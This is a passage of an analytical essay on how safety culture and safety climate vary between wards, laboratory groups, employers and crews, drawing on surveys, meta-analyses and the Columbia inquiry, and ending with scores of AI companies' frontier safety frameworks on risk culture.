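Deilkås, Hofoss and colleagues (2019), in *Opportunities for improvement in nursing homes*, surveyed 34 wards in all five nursing homes in Tønsberg. Of 463 staff, 288 (62%) replied. Differences between wards accounted for 14% of the variation in views of management, 13% in working conditions and 12% in safety climate, but only 3% in teamwork, far less than at Akershus, and none in stress recognition. Differences between the five homes accounted for less than 1% of the variation in every dimension.

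When the researchers then took account of each person's sex, age, length of service and whether Norwegian was their mother tongue, the differences between wards in safety climate disappeared. The differences in working conditions and views of management grew slightly. So who worked on each ward seems to explain the differences in safety climate, but not those in working conditions or views of management.

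One might conclude that the wards had no real differences in safety climate. That goes too far. If most people on one ward have a low opinion of its safety, they hold that opinion in common wherever it came from. What the adjustment changes is what a manager should expect. The low score would probably follow the staff if they moved to another ward, and replacing the ward's leader might not raise it. (The original estimate was also very uncertain, with a plausible range from 1% to 24%, so there may not have been much to explain.)

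Deilkås and colleagues also calculated r_wg for each ward. On safety climate, the median ward scored 0.82, well above the usual cut-off of 0.70, but scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.98. On working conditions, they ranged from 0.13 to 0.98. Some wards had only a handful of respondents, which makes extreme values more likely. Even so, members of a typical ward agreed fairly well. In the few wards where they did not, speaking of the ward's climate would be as misleading as speaking of the hospital's can be.

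### Workload, danger or culture?

In both the Dutch and the Swedish surveys, units differ most in how they rate staffing, which is more a working condition than a part of their culture. If a hospital's total score includes staffing, differences in that score between units may mostly reflect how busy they are rather than different safety cultures.

The size of a labour ward does not always show how busy it is. Ivert and colleagues draw attention to the low staffing scores of the two largest wards, A and C, which have about 4,700 and 3,900 births a year. But the smallest ward, G, with fewer than 1,200, scored 2.63, lower than A's 2.76.

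Workload could also lower scores on other dimensions. The Swedish survey included a second questionnaire, on readiness for change, which had separate questions about staff shortages. People who reported a greater shortage gave lower ratings to organisational learning (a correlation of −0.59), communication about error (−0.48) and their leaders' support for safety (−0.48). Overworked staff may have no time to discuss errors, or people in a bad mood may have rated everything more negatively. Teamwork ratings were less strongly correlated with shortage (−0.30), so differences in teamwork between wards are harder to attribute to workload.

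Differences between professions can come from working hours. Doctors on the Swedish wards rated staffing and work pace lower than midwives did (2.98 against 3.29). 87% of the doctors worked full-time and 87% rotated through all the shifts, while fewer than half of the midwives worked full-time and only 30% rotated. The two groups may therefore have been describing conditions at different times of day.

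Differences between professions can also come from how tasks are divided. Among nurse assistants, 86% had reported no safety events in the past year, compared with 46% of doctors and 37% of midwives. This gap may not reflect reporting culture alone, because Swedish midwives have the main responsibility for care during birth, with nurse assistants supporting them, and perhaps usually write the report for everybody in the room. The assistants also rated the frequency of event reporting higher than the other two groups did. They may have trusted their colleagues to report, or they may not have known how often events were reported, since around 30% of all respondents answered "don't know" to these questions.

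The most likely alternative explanation for the gap between ranks is that they differ in their exposure to danger. Suppose an infusion pump on a ward gives a false reading about once a week. The nurses see every failure, their supervisor hears about some of them, and the hospital's director reads one line in a quarterly report. Even if they all cared equally about patients and agreed on what to do about a faulty pump, their answers about safety would still differ in the order that the American surveys found. The narrower gap among doctors fits this explanation, because senior doctors often still treat patients.

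A less charitable explanation is that senior managers hold different assumptions about what counts as a problem, as we would expect from Schein's account of executives. The surveys cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because they record what people think of the hospital and not what they know about it. A researcher could show managers and nurses the same ten incident reports and ask which called for action. If their answers still differed, missing information would not explain the difference.

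Exposure may also explain part of the poor scores of emergency departments and intensive care. The nursing home questionnaire includes the statement "I would feel safe being treated here as a patient". That statement would tend to score lower in an intensive care unit, where patients are very ill and much can go wrong even when everyone is careful. Answers about how easy it is to learn from other people's errors depend less on how ill the patients are. In Ethiopia, intensive care also scored poorly on learning, so danger alone probably doesn't account for its scores.

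Differences between units are most likely to be cultural when the units do similar work and the differences concern how people treat one another and their mistakes. Such differences exist, but they are smaller than the headline figures. In Sweden, the ward accounted for 43% of the variation in ratings of staffing but only 5% in ratings of how colleagues and managers respond to error. In the Netherlands, the unit accounted for 32% of the variation in ratings of staffing and 4% in ratings of openness.

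Even this comparison separates workload from culture too sharply, because one can turn into the other. On a ward that has been short of nurses for years, staff may stop asking a colleague to check each dose, and then teach newcomers that the check is unnecessary. If the hospital hired more nurses and the checks resumed, the shortage had been the cause. If the new nurses learned to skip the checks too, the habit no longer depended on the shortage. Staff answered each of the surveys described here only once, so the results could not have distinguished between these two cases.

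## How much does it differ between groups in a research laboratory?

Safety culture seems likely to vary more between groups in research laboratories, a category that partly includes AI developers, than in hospitals or factories, because each research group has so much freedom to work in its own way. A university group typically has a principal investigator (PI), usually a professor who raises the money and chooses the projects, and a handful of students, postdoctoral researchers and technicians. Their experiments are often new, so no standard procedure covers them. The group is small enough for one careless person to change how everyone works. Since most members leave within a few years, the PI may be the only one who was there when the group's habits formed.

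This is a hypothesis, and turnover might instead make groups more alike. Newcomers bring habits from their last laboratory, and a group that keeps replacing its members may never develop assumptions of its own.

*Safe Science* (2014), a US National Research Council report by a committee of chemists, university leaders and safety specialists, followed serious and sometimes fatal accidents in university chemistry laboratories. The committee's specialists in safety culture had not encountered the "extraordinary autonomy" that chemical researchers have in matters of safety before. Some principal investigators (PIs) regarded inspections as a violation of their academic freedom. Students and postdoctoral researchers depended on their PI for money and for their careers, so they might hesitate to raise concerns. Yet the committee defined safety culture as an organisation's shared values, assumptions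 and beliefs about safety, which implies that a university has its own set. The committee relied on testimony, site visits, earlier research and its members' experience, and did not measure how much groups differed.

### Universities, government and industry

If autonomy makes groups differ, they should differ less in government and industry, where managers usually have more control. The American respondents to a 2012 survey were 991 people in university laboratories, 133 in government and 120 in industry, according to *Survey results link role of principal investigators to lab safety* (2015). *A new approach for explosion accident prevention in chemical research laboratories* reports that university staff wore protective equipment less than the others did. People who thought their experiments carried little risk also wore it less.

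This fits the idea that universities have less control over their researchers, but a lower average doesn't show that university groups vary more, because they could all be equally lax. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to compare groups within the same university, then within the same company or government laboratory.

Scientists in different fields seem to see safety differently. Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks* reports that 60% of chemists but only 30% of neuroscientists thought safety in their laboratory could be improved, apparently in the same survey. The gap might reflect different safety climates in chemistry and neuroscience departments, but the figures pool people from many employers, and chemists may have more dangerous jobs.

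### Interviews at Stanford

Stanford University's *Stanford Task Force Report* (2014) concluded that the university had no single safety culture, and that safety culture varied "group by group, laboratory by laboratory, building by building". One member of the task force had also served on the National Research Council's committee, so the two bodies were not entirely independent.

The task force also carried out a survey, but this conclusion came from interviews. Two researchers from PARC, a research company in Palo Alto, contacted 93 people and spoke to 48 of them. Their contacts at Stanford had suggested some of these people. The researchers did not score the groups, so they could not say how much the groups differed.

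The most useful interviews were with people who had seen more than one group. A graduate student described joining two laboratories. In one, the PI gave the student a very large packet of safety documents to read, then spent two or three hours asking what the student would do in various situations. In the other, the student watched the training videos and got a signature.

Another interviewee helped to look after safety in a nanofabrication laboratory that many groups shared. This person claimed to be able to tell which PI some of the visitors worked for by watching how they behaved, and to have been "right every time". Because the visitors used the same rooms and equipment, their surroundings do not explain the differences in their behaviour. This makes the account better evidence of different group cultures than a comparison of two separate laboratories would be. However, it is one person's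 recollection, and people tend to remember the guesses they got right.

Some of the variation between groups that do different work comes from the different dangers they face. One interviewee handled blood samples and generally felt safe, while another worked with arsenic, so the two would need different precautions even if they held the same assumptions. But researchers respond to the danger they perceive, and they get used to it. One who worked with a strongly alkaline solution every day admitted that it was no longer a worry, though perhaps it should be.

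### How much depends on the group leader?

Most interviewees named the PI as the main influence on a group's safety culture, and the Stanford University task force called PIs "the single most important element" in developing a strong one. The PARC interviewers were more cautious because many PIs were rarely in the laboratory. One interviewee saw the PI there once a week at most. Many people praised another interviewee's PI for leadership in safety, but that interviewee thought the group's daily work probably fell short of the PI's ideal. Whether people followed the PI's advice depended on who they were and how rushed they felt.

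In practice, many principal investigators (PIs) left safety to senior students and postdoctoral researchers, who taught newcomers by example. Some groups had a laboratory manager, and the interviewers thought a manager responsible for safety could have an enormous effect. Many groups also had a safety coordinator, but coordinators mostly dealt with compliance and did not feel entitled to check whether colleagues were working safely. Two groups with equally conscientious PIs could therefore have quite different safety habits if only one had a manager.

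The task force estimated that 60% to 80% of Stanford's laboratory researchers changed every four to five years. At that rate, a group of ten would keep only two to four of its members. If the group still did things the same way, its members must have been teaching their habits to newcomers, as Schein's account of culture requires. If the habits disappeared when one tidy postdoctoral researcher left, they belonged to that person rather than the group. Researchers would have to revisit the same groups several years later to find out which is more common.

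### Do group leaders and their staff agree?

Stanford and the University of Maryland surveyed principal investigators (PIs) and other researchers separately. At Stanford, 97 PIs and 364 bench researchers replied. Nearly 30% of the researchers did not agree that safety was the highest priority in their laboratory, compared with fewer than 5% of the PIs. Almost all the PIs (97%) believed that people in their laboratory swiftly corrected every safety-related mistake, but 20% of the researchers did not agree.

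The University of Maryland's 2014 *Research Safety Survey* received replies from 81 PIs and 143 other researchers. The table shows the percentage of each group that gave favourable answers to selected questions.

| Statement | PIs | Researchers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The PI has set clear rules for working alone | 81% | 50% | 31 |
| The PI gives feedback on safety | 75% | 45% | 30 |
| New hazardous materials or procedures need approval | 92% | 68% | 24 |
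| The PI enforces the laboratory's safety rules | 91% | 69% | 22 |
| Members can report unsafe conditions without fear | 96% | 87% | 9 |
| I wear the required protective equipment | 92% | 89% | 3 |

Three of the four largest gaps are on statements about what the PI does. PIs may rate themselves too generously, or they may have announced a rule at a meeting that half the current students did not attend. Half of the PIs spent less than two hours a day in the laboratory, while 58% of the researchers spent six or more. The smallest gap is on the statement about protective equipment, for which people described only their own conduct.

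These gaps resemble those between managers and front-line staff in American hospitals, but they do not show that PIs are unaware of what goes on in their own groups. The published comparisons are between PIs in general and researchers in general, and a gap of this kind can appear even if every PI agrees with the students in their own group. Scientific American suggested that PIs might be unaware when about 40% of junior scientists, but only 26% of senior ones, said that people in their laboratory worked alone every day.

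Suppose a department has ten groups, each led by one PI. Eight groups have three researchers each, and these groups have clear rules for working alone. The other two have twelve researchers each and no clear rules. Everyone knows whether their own group has clear rules and answers truthfully. Then 80% of the PIs report clear rules but only 50% of the researchers do, which is almost exactly the result in Maryland. The whole gap comes from differences between groups, since the members of each group agree.

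The size of a laboratory may matter too. Lab News' *Are you safe in your lab?* reports that 45% of survey respondents thought safety could be improved, rising to 55% among those in larger laboratories. PIs and their staff probably disagree about some things, since their daily work is so different. But the published figures don't show how much of the difference in views lies within groups and how much between them.

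### Five employers on one project at Los Alamos

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Independent Oversight Assessment of Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012) produced much better numbers, though not about research groups. It concerned a project to design and build new laboratory buildings at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government nuclear weapons laboratory, at an estimated cost of more than $4 billion. The department had ordered the assessment because of concerns about safety culture at another of its projects, a waste treatment plant at Hanford.

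The assessors invited 843 people to take a survey, and 707 (84%) did. They also spoke to 131 people in interviews and focus groups. They compared the federal office that oversaw the project, the laboratory, two design subcontractors (Sargent & Lundy and Merrick & Company), and everyone else. The table gives the approximate percentage of each group that agreed with each of six statements.

| Statement | Federal office | Laboratory | Sargent & Lundy | Merrick | Others |
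|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I can openly challenge management's decisions | 95% | 60% | 68% | 48% | 68% |
| I can approach managers with concerns | 95% | 80% | 85% | 75% | 78% |
| Everyone is responsible for identifying problems | 95% | 80% | 78% | 70% | 80% |
| Management wants people to report concerns | 88% | 75% | 82% | 70% | 78% |
| Management does not tolerate retaliation | 80% | 75% | 78% | 65% | 65% |
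| Management encourages constructive criticism | 62% | 68% | 80% | 70% | 70% |

The consultants who analysed the results concluded that there were "significant cultural differences" within the project. The federal office and Merrick differed by 47 points on challenging decisions, a very large gap for people working on the same buildings. But the order of the groups depended on the question. The federal office scored highest on five statements and lowest on constructive criticism. Its staff apparently felt free to object but did not feel that anybody wanted them to. The organisations did not differ significantly on a set of questions about how well people coordinated their work, so the project may have had something like a single climate for coordination and at least two for speaking up.

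The consultants suggested several reasons for the differences, including that Merrick's and Sargent & Lundy's staff worked away from the project office. They recommended moving more people to one site. Distance cannot fully explain the differences, because Sargent & Lundy's staff were more positive than the laboratory's staff on five of the six statements.

Merrick's staff also gave quite different impressions in the survey and in person. In the survey they were the most negative group on most statements. But in interviews and focus groups, everyone from Merrick who rated how well the project identified and resolved problems rated it highly. Very few people were involved, since Merrick's staff completed only 76 ratings across ten topics, or about eight for each. They may have been more guarded in front of an assessor. Or they may have had their own company in mind, since they spoke well of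 the "Merrick Way" of valuing safety, in which case they trusted their company's safety culture but were less sure of the project's managers.

The U.S. Department of Energy compared employers and pooled everyone from the laboratory who worked on the project, so the results cannot show whether research groups at Los Alamos differed. They do suggest that large differences can arise without autonomous PIs or a steady turnover of students, because the construction project had neither.

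### Too few answers from each group

The university surveys had far lower response rates than the Los Alamos survey. About 14% of PIs and 10% of bench researchers replied at Stanford, and 15–20% of PIs and 4–7% of bench researchers replied at Maryland. Both universities published margins of error (5 points for Stanford's researchers and 7 points for Maryland's survey as a whole), but these account only for chance, not for differences between the people who replied and those who did not.

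Neither university received enough responses to test whether groups differ. Stanford estimated that it had about 700 PIs and 3,600 bench researchers, or roughly five researchers per group. At a response rate of 10%, that is an average of one respondent for every two groups. Calculating r_wg, a measure of agreement within a group, requires at least two respondents, so most groups could not have had one. There was little basis for an ICC(1) either.

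A proper test would involve surveying every member of several dozen research groups and estimating how much of the variation in safety climate lies between departments, groups and individuals, as Deilkås and Hofoss did at Akershus. If departments and groups together accounted for 30% of the variation, about twice the share for departments and wards at Akershus, the result would support the hypothesis.

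Even then, it would be hard to say which groups were better. If the group accounted for 15% of the variation and all five members answered, ICC(2) would be only 0.47, well below the usual threshold of 0.70. To reach that threshold, the group would have to account for about 32%. Research groups' small size makes them likely to differ, but it also makes their averages unreliable.

Most of the university evidence is also self-reported. Most of Stanford's researchers thought that they were more safety-conscious than their co-workers, which is unlikely to be true of all of them. In Maryland, 89% of researchers said that they wore the required protective equipment. Someone could check that in an afternoon by walking through the laboratories unannounced and counting safety glasses.

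## Do differences inside an organisation make accidents more likely?

Suppose a shipyard's welders score 2 out of 5 for safety climate and its painters score 4, and then a welder gets badly burned. The welders' poor safety climate might have contributed to the accident. Disagreement among the welders might also have contributed, if some of them check for fumes before lighting a torch and others don't. Or the cause might be the gap between the crews, if the painters knew about the fumes and never told the welders. The term "fragmented" safety culture can blur these three explanations, but the evidence for them differs a lot.

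### Units with low scores

The best evidence is about low scores. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) pooled earlier studies and corrected the correlations for unreliable measurement.

| Correlation of safety climate with | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Safe behaviour | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Accidents and injuries | −0.14 | −0.39 |

The correlation of −0.39 comes from 13 samples covering 421 groups, and its plausible range is −0.48 to −0.29. If climate scores and accident rates both followed a bell curve, about 63% of groups with below-average climate scores would have above-average accident rates, compared with 37% of the other groups. This is only a rough guide, because accident counts are usually lopsided. A safety manager could reasonably use the scores to decide which crews to visit first, but would often be wrong about a particular crew.

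One person's opinion predicts accidents much less well. Most people have no accident in a given year, and a worker who thinks highly of the company's safety can still get hurt by a careless colleague.

Some of these correlations may come from shared-method bias, which arises when the same people supply both measurements. Someone in a good mood may rate the climate highly and also claim to follow every rule. Among the studies of individuals, 92% of the outcome measures were self-reports, so the 0.49 for safe behaviour is probably too high. But this bias can't explain the result for accidents in groups, where the correlation was −0.42 when the accident data came from medical or official records and only −0.21 when workers reported their own accidents.

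Employees may leave up to two thirds of workplace injuries unreported, partly for fear of discipline, according to a US government audit cited in *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010). If that fear is most common in crews with poor climates, injury records make those crews look safer than they are, and the true link is stronger than −0.42. Under-reporting may also affect the hospital results in *Safety Organizing Scale*, where Vogus and Sutcliffe found that questionnaire scores varied within hospitals and that higher scores went with fewer *reported* medication errors and falls over the next six months.

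### Whose opinion predicts harm to patients?

Front-line staff and senior managers rate the same hospital differently, so it matters whose ratings are associated with harm to patients. Singer, Lin and colleagues (2009), in *Relationship of safety climate and safety performance in hospitals*, compared a 2004 staff survey in 91 American hospitals with Medicare's 2005 treatment records. They counted events that may indicate unsafe care and adjusted for the patients' initial risk.

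Hospitals with better safety climates had fewer events that could harm patients. The link was strong for bed sores, according to *Hospitals with better safety climates have fewer events that can potentially harm patients*, a summary of the study. When the researchers analysed front-line workers and senior managers separately, only better ratings by front-line workers predicted fewer events.

The obvious explanation is that nurses see whether anyone turns a bedridden patient every few hours, and the finance director doesn't. Another possible explanation is that a hospital has few senior managers, so their average is less reliable than that of its front-line staff. An unreliable measure predicts badly even when the opinions behind it are sound. The study therefore gives a hospital good reason to ask its front-line staff, but much weaker reason to think that managers' opinions are worthless.

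### Injuries also change the climate

An injury can cause a low score on a safety climate survey. After a colleague loses a finger in a press, for example, people may well decide that the company doesn't care about safety. Beus and colleagues complained that many studies treat climate as the cause of injuries even though they count injuries from before the survey, so they pooled the studies separately according to whether the injuries or the survey came first.

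For groups, past injuries correlated with later climate at −0.29, and climate correlated with later injuries at −0.24. Beus and colleagues concluded that injuries predict climate better than climate predicts injuries. But one correlation is based on only 251 groups and the other on 448, so the difference could easily be due to chance. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke, which they discuss, found the opposite, though it mixed individuals with groups.

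The comparison does show that Christian and colleagues' −0.39 should not be read as the effect of climate on accidents, since it combines studies of both kinds. The two similar correlations may mean that climate and accidents affect each other, or that something else, such as dangerous work, causes both the injuries and the low climate scores.

There is some support for the third possibility. Some questionnaires include statements that have little to do with climate, such as how risky the job is. At the group level, past injuries correlated more strongly with scores on questionnaires that had more of these statements. For example, a questionnaire that asks about job risk will give roofers a worse climate score than clerks because roofers know their work is dangerous.

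Safety climate also predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over longer periods. A survey score therefore goes out of date, perhaps because crews change their supervisors, members and equipment.

### When members of a unit disagree

Close agreement within a group, known as climate strength, probably doesn't always make the group safer, because a crew can agree that safety comes last. The usual theory is that agreement makes the group's average climate score a better guide to what its members do. Beus and colleagues, in *The influence of organizational tenure on safety climate strength* (2010), cite earlier work in which members of groups with closer agreement also behaved more alike.

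Researchers can test the theory with an equation like this:

safe behaviour = a + b × level + c × strength + d × (level × strength)

Here, level is how far the group's average is above or below other groups' averages. If the theory is right, d is positive, meaning that agreement helps a group with a good climate and makes things worse in a group with a bad one.

The evidence for d is poor. *Organizational climate profiles* (He and colleagues, 2023) reports that this traditional test generally did not support such an interaction. The researchers then sorted groups into types, a method they regard as more sensitive, and found that groups with strong, favourable climates tended to have better outcomes than groups with weaker, less favourable ones. The method may be more sensitive, but those two types differ in how favourable the climate is as well as in how much members agree about it, so comparing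 them can't show that agreement made any difference.

Climate strength alone is also a weak predictor of safe behaviour. In Zohar and Luria's 2005 study of Israeli factories, a group's safe behaviour correlated with its climate level at 0.38 but with its climate strength at only 0.14. Level and strength also correlated with each other, at 0.32, and controlling for level reduces the correlation between strength and safe behaviour to about 0.02.

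A divided unit may still be dangerous in ways that these studies would miss. If four fitters work on the same high-voltage line and one doesn't bother to check that the power is off, the other three may be in danger however careful they are. The safety of such a crew depends on its least careful member, and researchers can't identify that person from an average or a measure of spread.

### How supervisors make groups differ

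Zohar and Luria collected questionnaires from 3,952 workers in 401 groups at 36 factories. The workers rated top management on 27 statements and their own supervisor on another 27, and the researchers used 16 from each set to calculate the scores. Over the next three months, observers made seven random visits to each group and recorded the percentage of behaviour that was safe. An inspector separately audited each factory's control of hazards such as noise, fire and toxic materials. Shared-method bias isn't a concern because the outcomes didn't come from the workers.

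Factories with better company climates tended to have groups with better climates (a correlation of 0.41). Company climate, together with the factory's level of risk, accounted for about 5% of the differences in how safely groups behaved. Adding group climate raised that to 19%, and company climate then no longer made a significant difference. Top management seems to influence how safely people work mainly by affecting what supervisors do.

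Suppose a company requires workers to switch off a conveyor before they clear a jam. One supervisor insists on it, but another tells the crew to leave the belt running whenever an order is late. Both crews have read the rule, but only the first believes it has to follow it. Supervisors always have some discretion like this, because rules never cover every situation and safety often competes with speed. Workers also have good reason to pay attention to their supervisor's priorities, since they hear from the supervisor every day but rarely get a pay rise or a promotion.

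*How is safety climate formed* (He and colleagues, 2019) compares situational, interpersonal and personal influences on safety climate and reports that interpersonal influences had the strongest effects.

Companies can reduce this discretion. Groups differed less in factories with routine work and detailed procedures (a correlation of −0.24), and in factories where workers agreed more about top management (−0.19). They differed least where both were true.

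### Does the spread itself do harm?

Making groups more alike may not be an improvement. Zohar and Luria found that 84% of the groups whose safety climates were far from their company's had a better climate than the company. They suggest that top managers tolerate supervisors who are stricter about safety than the company is, provided it doesn't cost too much, but not supervisors who are laxer. The 84% figure is hard to reconcile with their averages, though, because workers rated their supervisors lower (3.37) than top management (3.69). The researchers may have adjusted the scales before comparing them.

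Factories with more varied groups did not do worse on safety, as they should have if differences between groups caused unsafe behaviour. The correlation between a factory's variability and its groups' safe behaviour was 0.12, meaning that more varied factories behaved slightly more safely, and the correlation with the inspector's audit was −0.02. With only 36 factories, a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

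Spread might also matter for a mathematical reason. Two companies could each have two equally large crews and an average safety climate score of 3. In the first company both crews score 3, and in the second they score 4 and 2. If each point lost adds one accident a year, so that crews scoring 4, 3 and 2 have one, two and three accidents, both companies have four. If each point lost instead doubles the number of accidents, crews with those scores have one, two and four. The first company then still has four accidents a year, but the second has five.

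Unequal scores raise the total number of accidents if a climate score below the average adds more accidents than a score the same distance above it prevents. We don't know whether it does, because a correlation assumes a straight-line relationship between climate scores and accidents. Even if the relationship is a straight line, the crew that scores 2 has three quarters of the accidents in the company with varied scores.

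None of this evidence covers failures between groups, such as the painters' failure to warn the welders. Zohar and Luria's observers watched how people in each group behaved, so they would not have noticed when a warning did not get from one group to another. The evidence on such failures comes mainly from accident inquiries.

### How a warning got lost at NASA

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle *Columbia* took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA engineers saw the impact on film the next day but couldn't tell how much damage it had done. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report (2003) describes what happened to their concern.

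A team of NASA and contractor engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the team, sent the request through his own engineering department instead of through the managers running the mission. The Board thought this made the request look like a matter of engineering interest rather than something the mission needed. Other requests had reached managers by different routes. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, tried to find out from colleagues who needed the pictures, didn't get a clear answer, and ended the effort to get them on 22 January.

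The engineers needed pictures to show that the damage might be serious, but they had to show this before they could get the pictures. Rocha wrote an email objecting to the decision and mentioned NASA's posters that read "If it's not safe, say so". He showed the email to a colleague but didn't send it, and later explained that he hadn't wanted to bypass the chain of command.

On 24 January the engineers presented their analysis to a manager. They concluded that the damage probably didn't endanger the crew, but stressed how uncertain this was. The manager gave Ham's team a short oral summary that left out most of the uncertainty. *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

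People who want a uniform safety culture can point to the gap between engineers and managers. The engineers thought uncertainty about the wing was a reason to look at it, while the managers wanted proof of a problem first. If both groups had assumed that an unexplained impact calls for a closer look, it wouldn't have mattered which office the request went through.

But the inquiry also contains good evidence against uniformity. Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights, and they had all returned. Over the years, engineers as well as managers had come to accept foam strikes as a maintenance problem, and they were wrong. The Board also complained that NASA had "stifled professional differences of opinion". If everyone at NASA had agreed with Ham, the organisation would have been more uniform, but nobody would have asked for the pictures.

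### The case for different viewpoints

The sociologist Barry Turner studied British disasters for his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), which he later revised with the psychologist Nick Pidgeon. He argued that disasters usually develop over a long period, as warning signs build up and people overlook them because they don't fit what everyone believes. Different people also hold different information about the same problem, and can never all have the same picture of it.

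Differences between groups make communication difficult, but they also give an organisation more chances to notice a problem. A mechanic may hear a bearing grinding, while an accountant notices that the factory is buying twice as many bearings as last year. Stian Antonsen, a Norwegian safety researcher, therefore advises companies to aim for a common language and mutual understanding between groups instead of organisation-wide consensus.

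This argument is plausible, but its evidence has the same weakness as the evidence for uniformity. Investigators study disasters, so they find the ignored warnings that turned out to be right. They seldom find the many worries that managers ignored without harm, or the occasions when a common outlook prevented an accident.

### Agreement on some things and variety in others

The two sides seem to disagree less than they first appear to, because they mostly describe different stages of the same process. Variety helps people notice a danger, and agreement then helps the warning reach someone who can act on it.

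Suppose each of four inspectors has a 30% chance of spotting a crack. If they all look for the same things in the same places, they will all spot it or all miss it, so the chance that at least one spots it is still 30%. If they look for different things and their chances are independent, that chance rises to 76%. Any warning then has to pass through two managers, and the table gives the chance that it gets through.

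| | Inspectors all look for the same things | Inspectors look for different things |
|---|---|---|
| Each manager passes on half of all warnings | 8% | 19% |
| Each manager passes on nine in ten | 24% | 62% |

With these invented numbers, an organisation with four varied inspectors and unreliable managers does slightly worse than one with four identical inspectors and reliable managers. An organisation with both varied inspectors and reliable managers does far better than either.

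So an organisation could sensibly want everyone to agree that people should report what worries them, that anyone may stop the work, and that nobody gets punished for a false alarm. It could still let people disagree about where danger is most likely to come from. This would fit Weick's view that people who act separately need a few shared premises.

An agreement that everyone may raise concerns has to include the powerful, because it means little if staff know that some people are exempt. *Making Culture Change Happen* (Mannion, 2022) describes an American medical centre where interviewers found a "culture of fear". Staff called certain people in positions of power "untouchables" because they could apparently behave badly without consequences. Staff were also reluctant to speak up because of what they expected to happen if they complained.

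What people notice also can't always be separated from what they report. The Danish workers who believed that skilful people were not in danger probably saw many hazards that they didn't think worth mentioning. People who look for different things will also raise more false alarms, which may make managers less willing to listen to the next alarm.

The case for variety doesn't excuse low scores, either. A climate survey measures how much priority safety gets, and a crew that gives it low priority isn't adding a different view of danger. If the welders score 2 and the painters 4, the shipyard has no reason to preserve that gap. It might have good reason to keep the welders' concern about fire and the painters' concern about fumes, but the scores wouldn't show that difference.

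### Major accidents are too rare to count

Nobody has tested these ideas directly against disasters, and doing so would be very hard. Suppose a group of workers has a major accident once in 500 years on average, and groups with poor climates have them twice as often as groups with good ones. Researchers would need about 65 accidents to have a good chance of detecting that difference. If they followed 400 groups, roughly as many as Zohar and Luria studied, that would take about 80 years.

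Researchers therefore count minor injuries or watch how people behave, and hope that these have the same causes as disasters, but sometimes they don't. BP's Texas City refinery, for example, had a good record on personal injuries before the explosion that killed 15 people in 2005. A climate in which everyone wears a hard hat and holds the handrail may not lead anyone to fix a faulty level gauge.

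Even for injuries, there is less evidence about the more serious ones. Beus and colleagues found a correlation of −0.08 between safety climate and injuries in studies that measured climate first and counted only injuries serious enough that US employers must record them. This result came from two samples with 50 groups in total, so it is compatible with a moderate link or with none. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (2004) likewise found the path from climate through behaviour to accidents less clear-cut than people commonly assume.

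Newer research has not settled the matter. *Enhancing hospital safety* (2025) reports a high coefficient of 0.62 between safety climate and safety performance, but notes that researchers still need to establish whether climate is the cause.

### Experiments with low-scoring units

The best way to test whether a poor climate causes accidents is to improve the climate in some groups and not in others. Zohar did something like this in an experiment published in 2002, one of the studies that Christian and colleagues pooled. Some supervisors and their managers received weekly feedback on how often the supervisors talked to their workers about safety. These supervisors began to talk about safety more often, while the others did not change. In the groups whose supervisors received feedback, minor injuries fell, more workers wore earplugs, and climate scores rose.

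This experiment is better evidence of cause than the correlations, and it fits the finding that company climate works through supervisors. However, the supervisors may have prevented injuries simply by checking on people, with the better climate scores as a by-product. The experiment also covered only minor injuries and didn't target groups that had scored badly.

Trials that single out low-scoring units seem scarce. In healthcare, Mannion considers the evidence behind culture change "rather thin" and doubts that simple top-down attempts to engineer it will work.

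Without a comparison group, a hospital that tries to help its lowest-scoring wards is likely to overestimate how much it helped. Part of a very low score is bad luck, such as a survey that arrived after a terrible week. If ward averages have a reliability of 0.71, as in Sorra and Dyer's American data, a ward that scores 10 points below average this year should score only about 7 points below average next year, even if the hospital does nothing. The hospital might credit a training course with that 3-point gain. To find out whether the course worked, it would have to send a random half of its low-scoring wards on the course and compare the two halves a year later, preferably on harm to patients as well as on survey scores.

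## What is known about safety culture inside AI developers?

Researchers can compare hospital wards and factory crews because published staff surveys report results by group. No AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) appears to have published such a survey of its teams. Outsiders mostly use documents to judge each company as a whole. To learn about differences inside a company, they have to rely on staff who resign, sign letters, go to court or talk to interviewers, and on news of reorganisations.

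### What twelve companies promise

People who manage AI risks usually speak of "risk culture", a term from finance that means roughly what other industries call safety culture. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, looked for signs of it in the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies. These are public documents in which companies explain how they will recognise and control catastrophic risks from their models, such as help with making biological weapons. The companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write them.

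The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company got 0% on a criterion if its framework didn't mention the subject, 50% if it gave decent information but left important gaps, and 100% if its treatment was exemplary. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Three of the criteria concern culture.

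| Criterion | Higher scores | Lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' stated commitment to managing risk | Amazon, Anthropic, G42 and xAI, 50% each | Google DeepMind and Meta, 10% each |
| Risk culture in daily work | NVIDIA, 75%; Anthropic and xAI, 50% each | Eight of the 12 companies, 10% or lower |
| Speaking up about problems | Anthropic and G42, 90% each; Microsoft and xAI, 75% each | OpenAI, 25%; most of the others, 10% or lower |

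(Stelling and colleagues put eight companies at 10% or lower for speaking up as well, but the five higher scores leave room for only seven.)

Even on paper, a company can be strong on one aspect of safety culture and weak on another. NVIDIA came top for daily work because it promised safety drills, interviews with engineers about early warning signs, and "risk-aware practices" for engineers, researchers and product managers. But it was not among the leaders for speaking up. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, shared the top score for speaking up but was not among the leaders for daily work. (SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did the evaluation, had helped G42 write its framework.)

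Some of the scores are based on very little evidence. Anthropic got its 50% for daily work by promising regular information security training. xAI got the same score for saying that it might survey employees about important future developments in AI, which is very different from asking them whether they would dare to delay a release.

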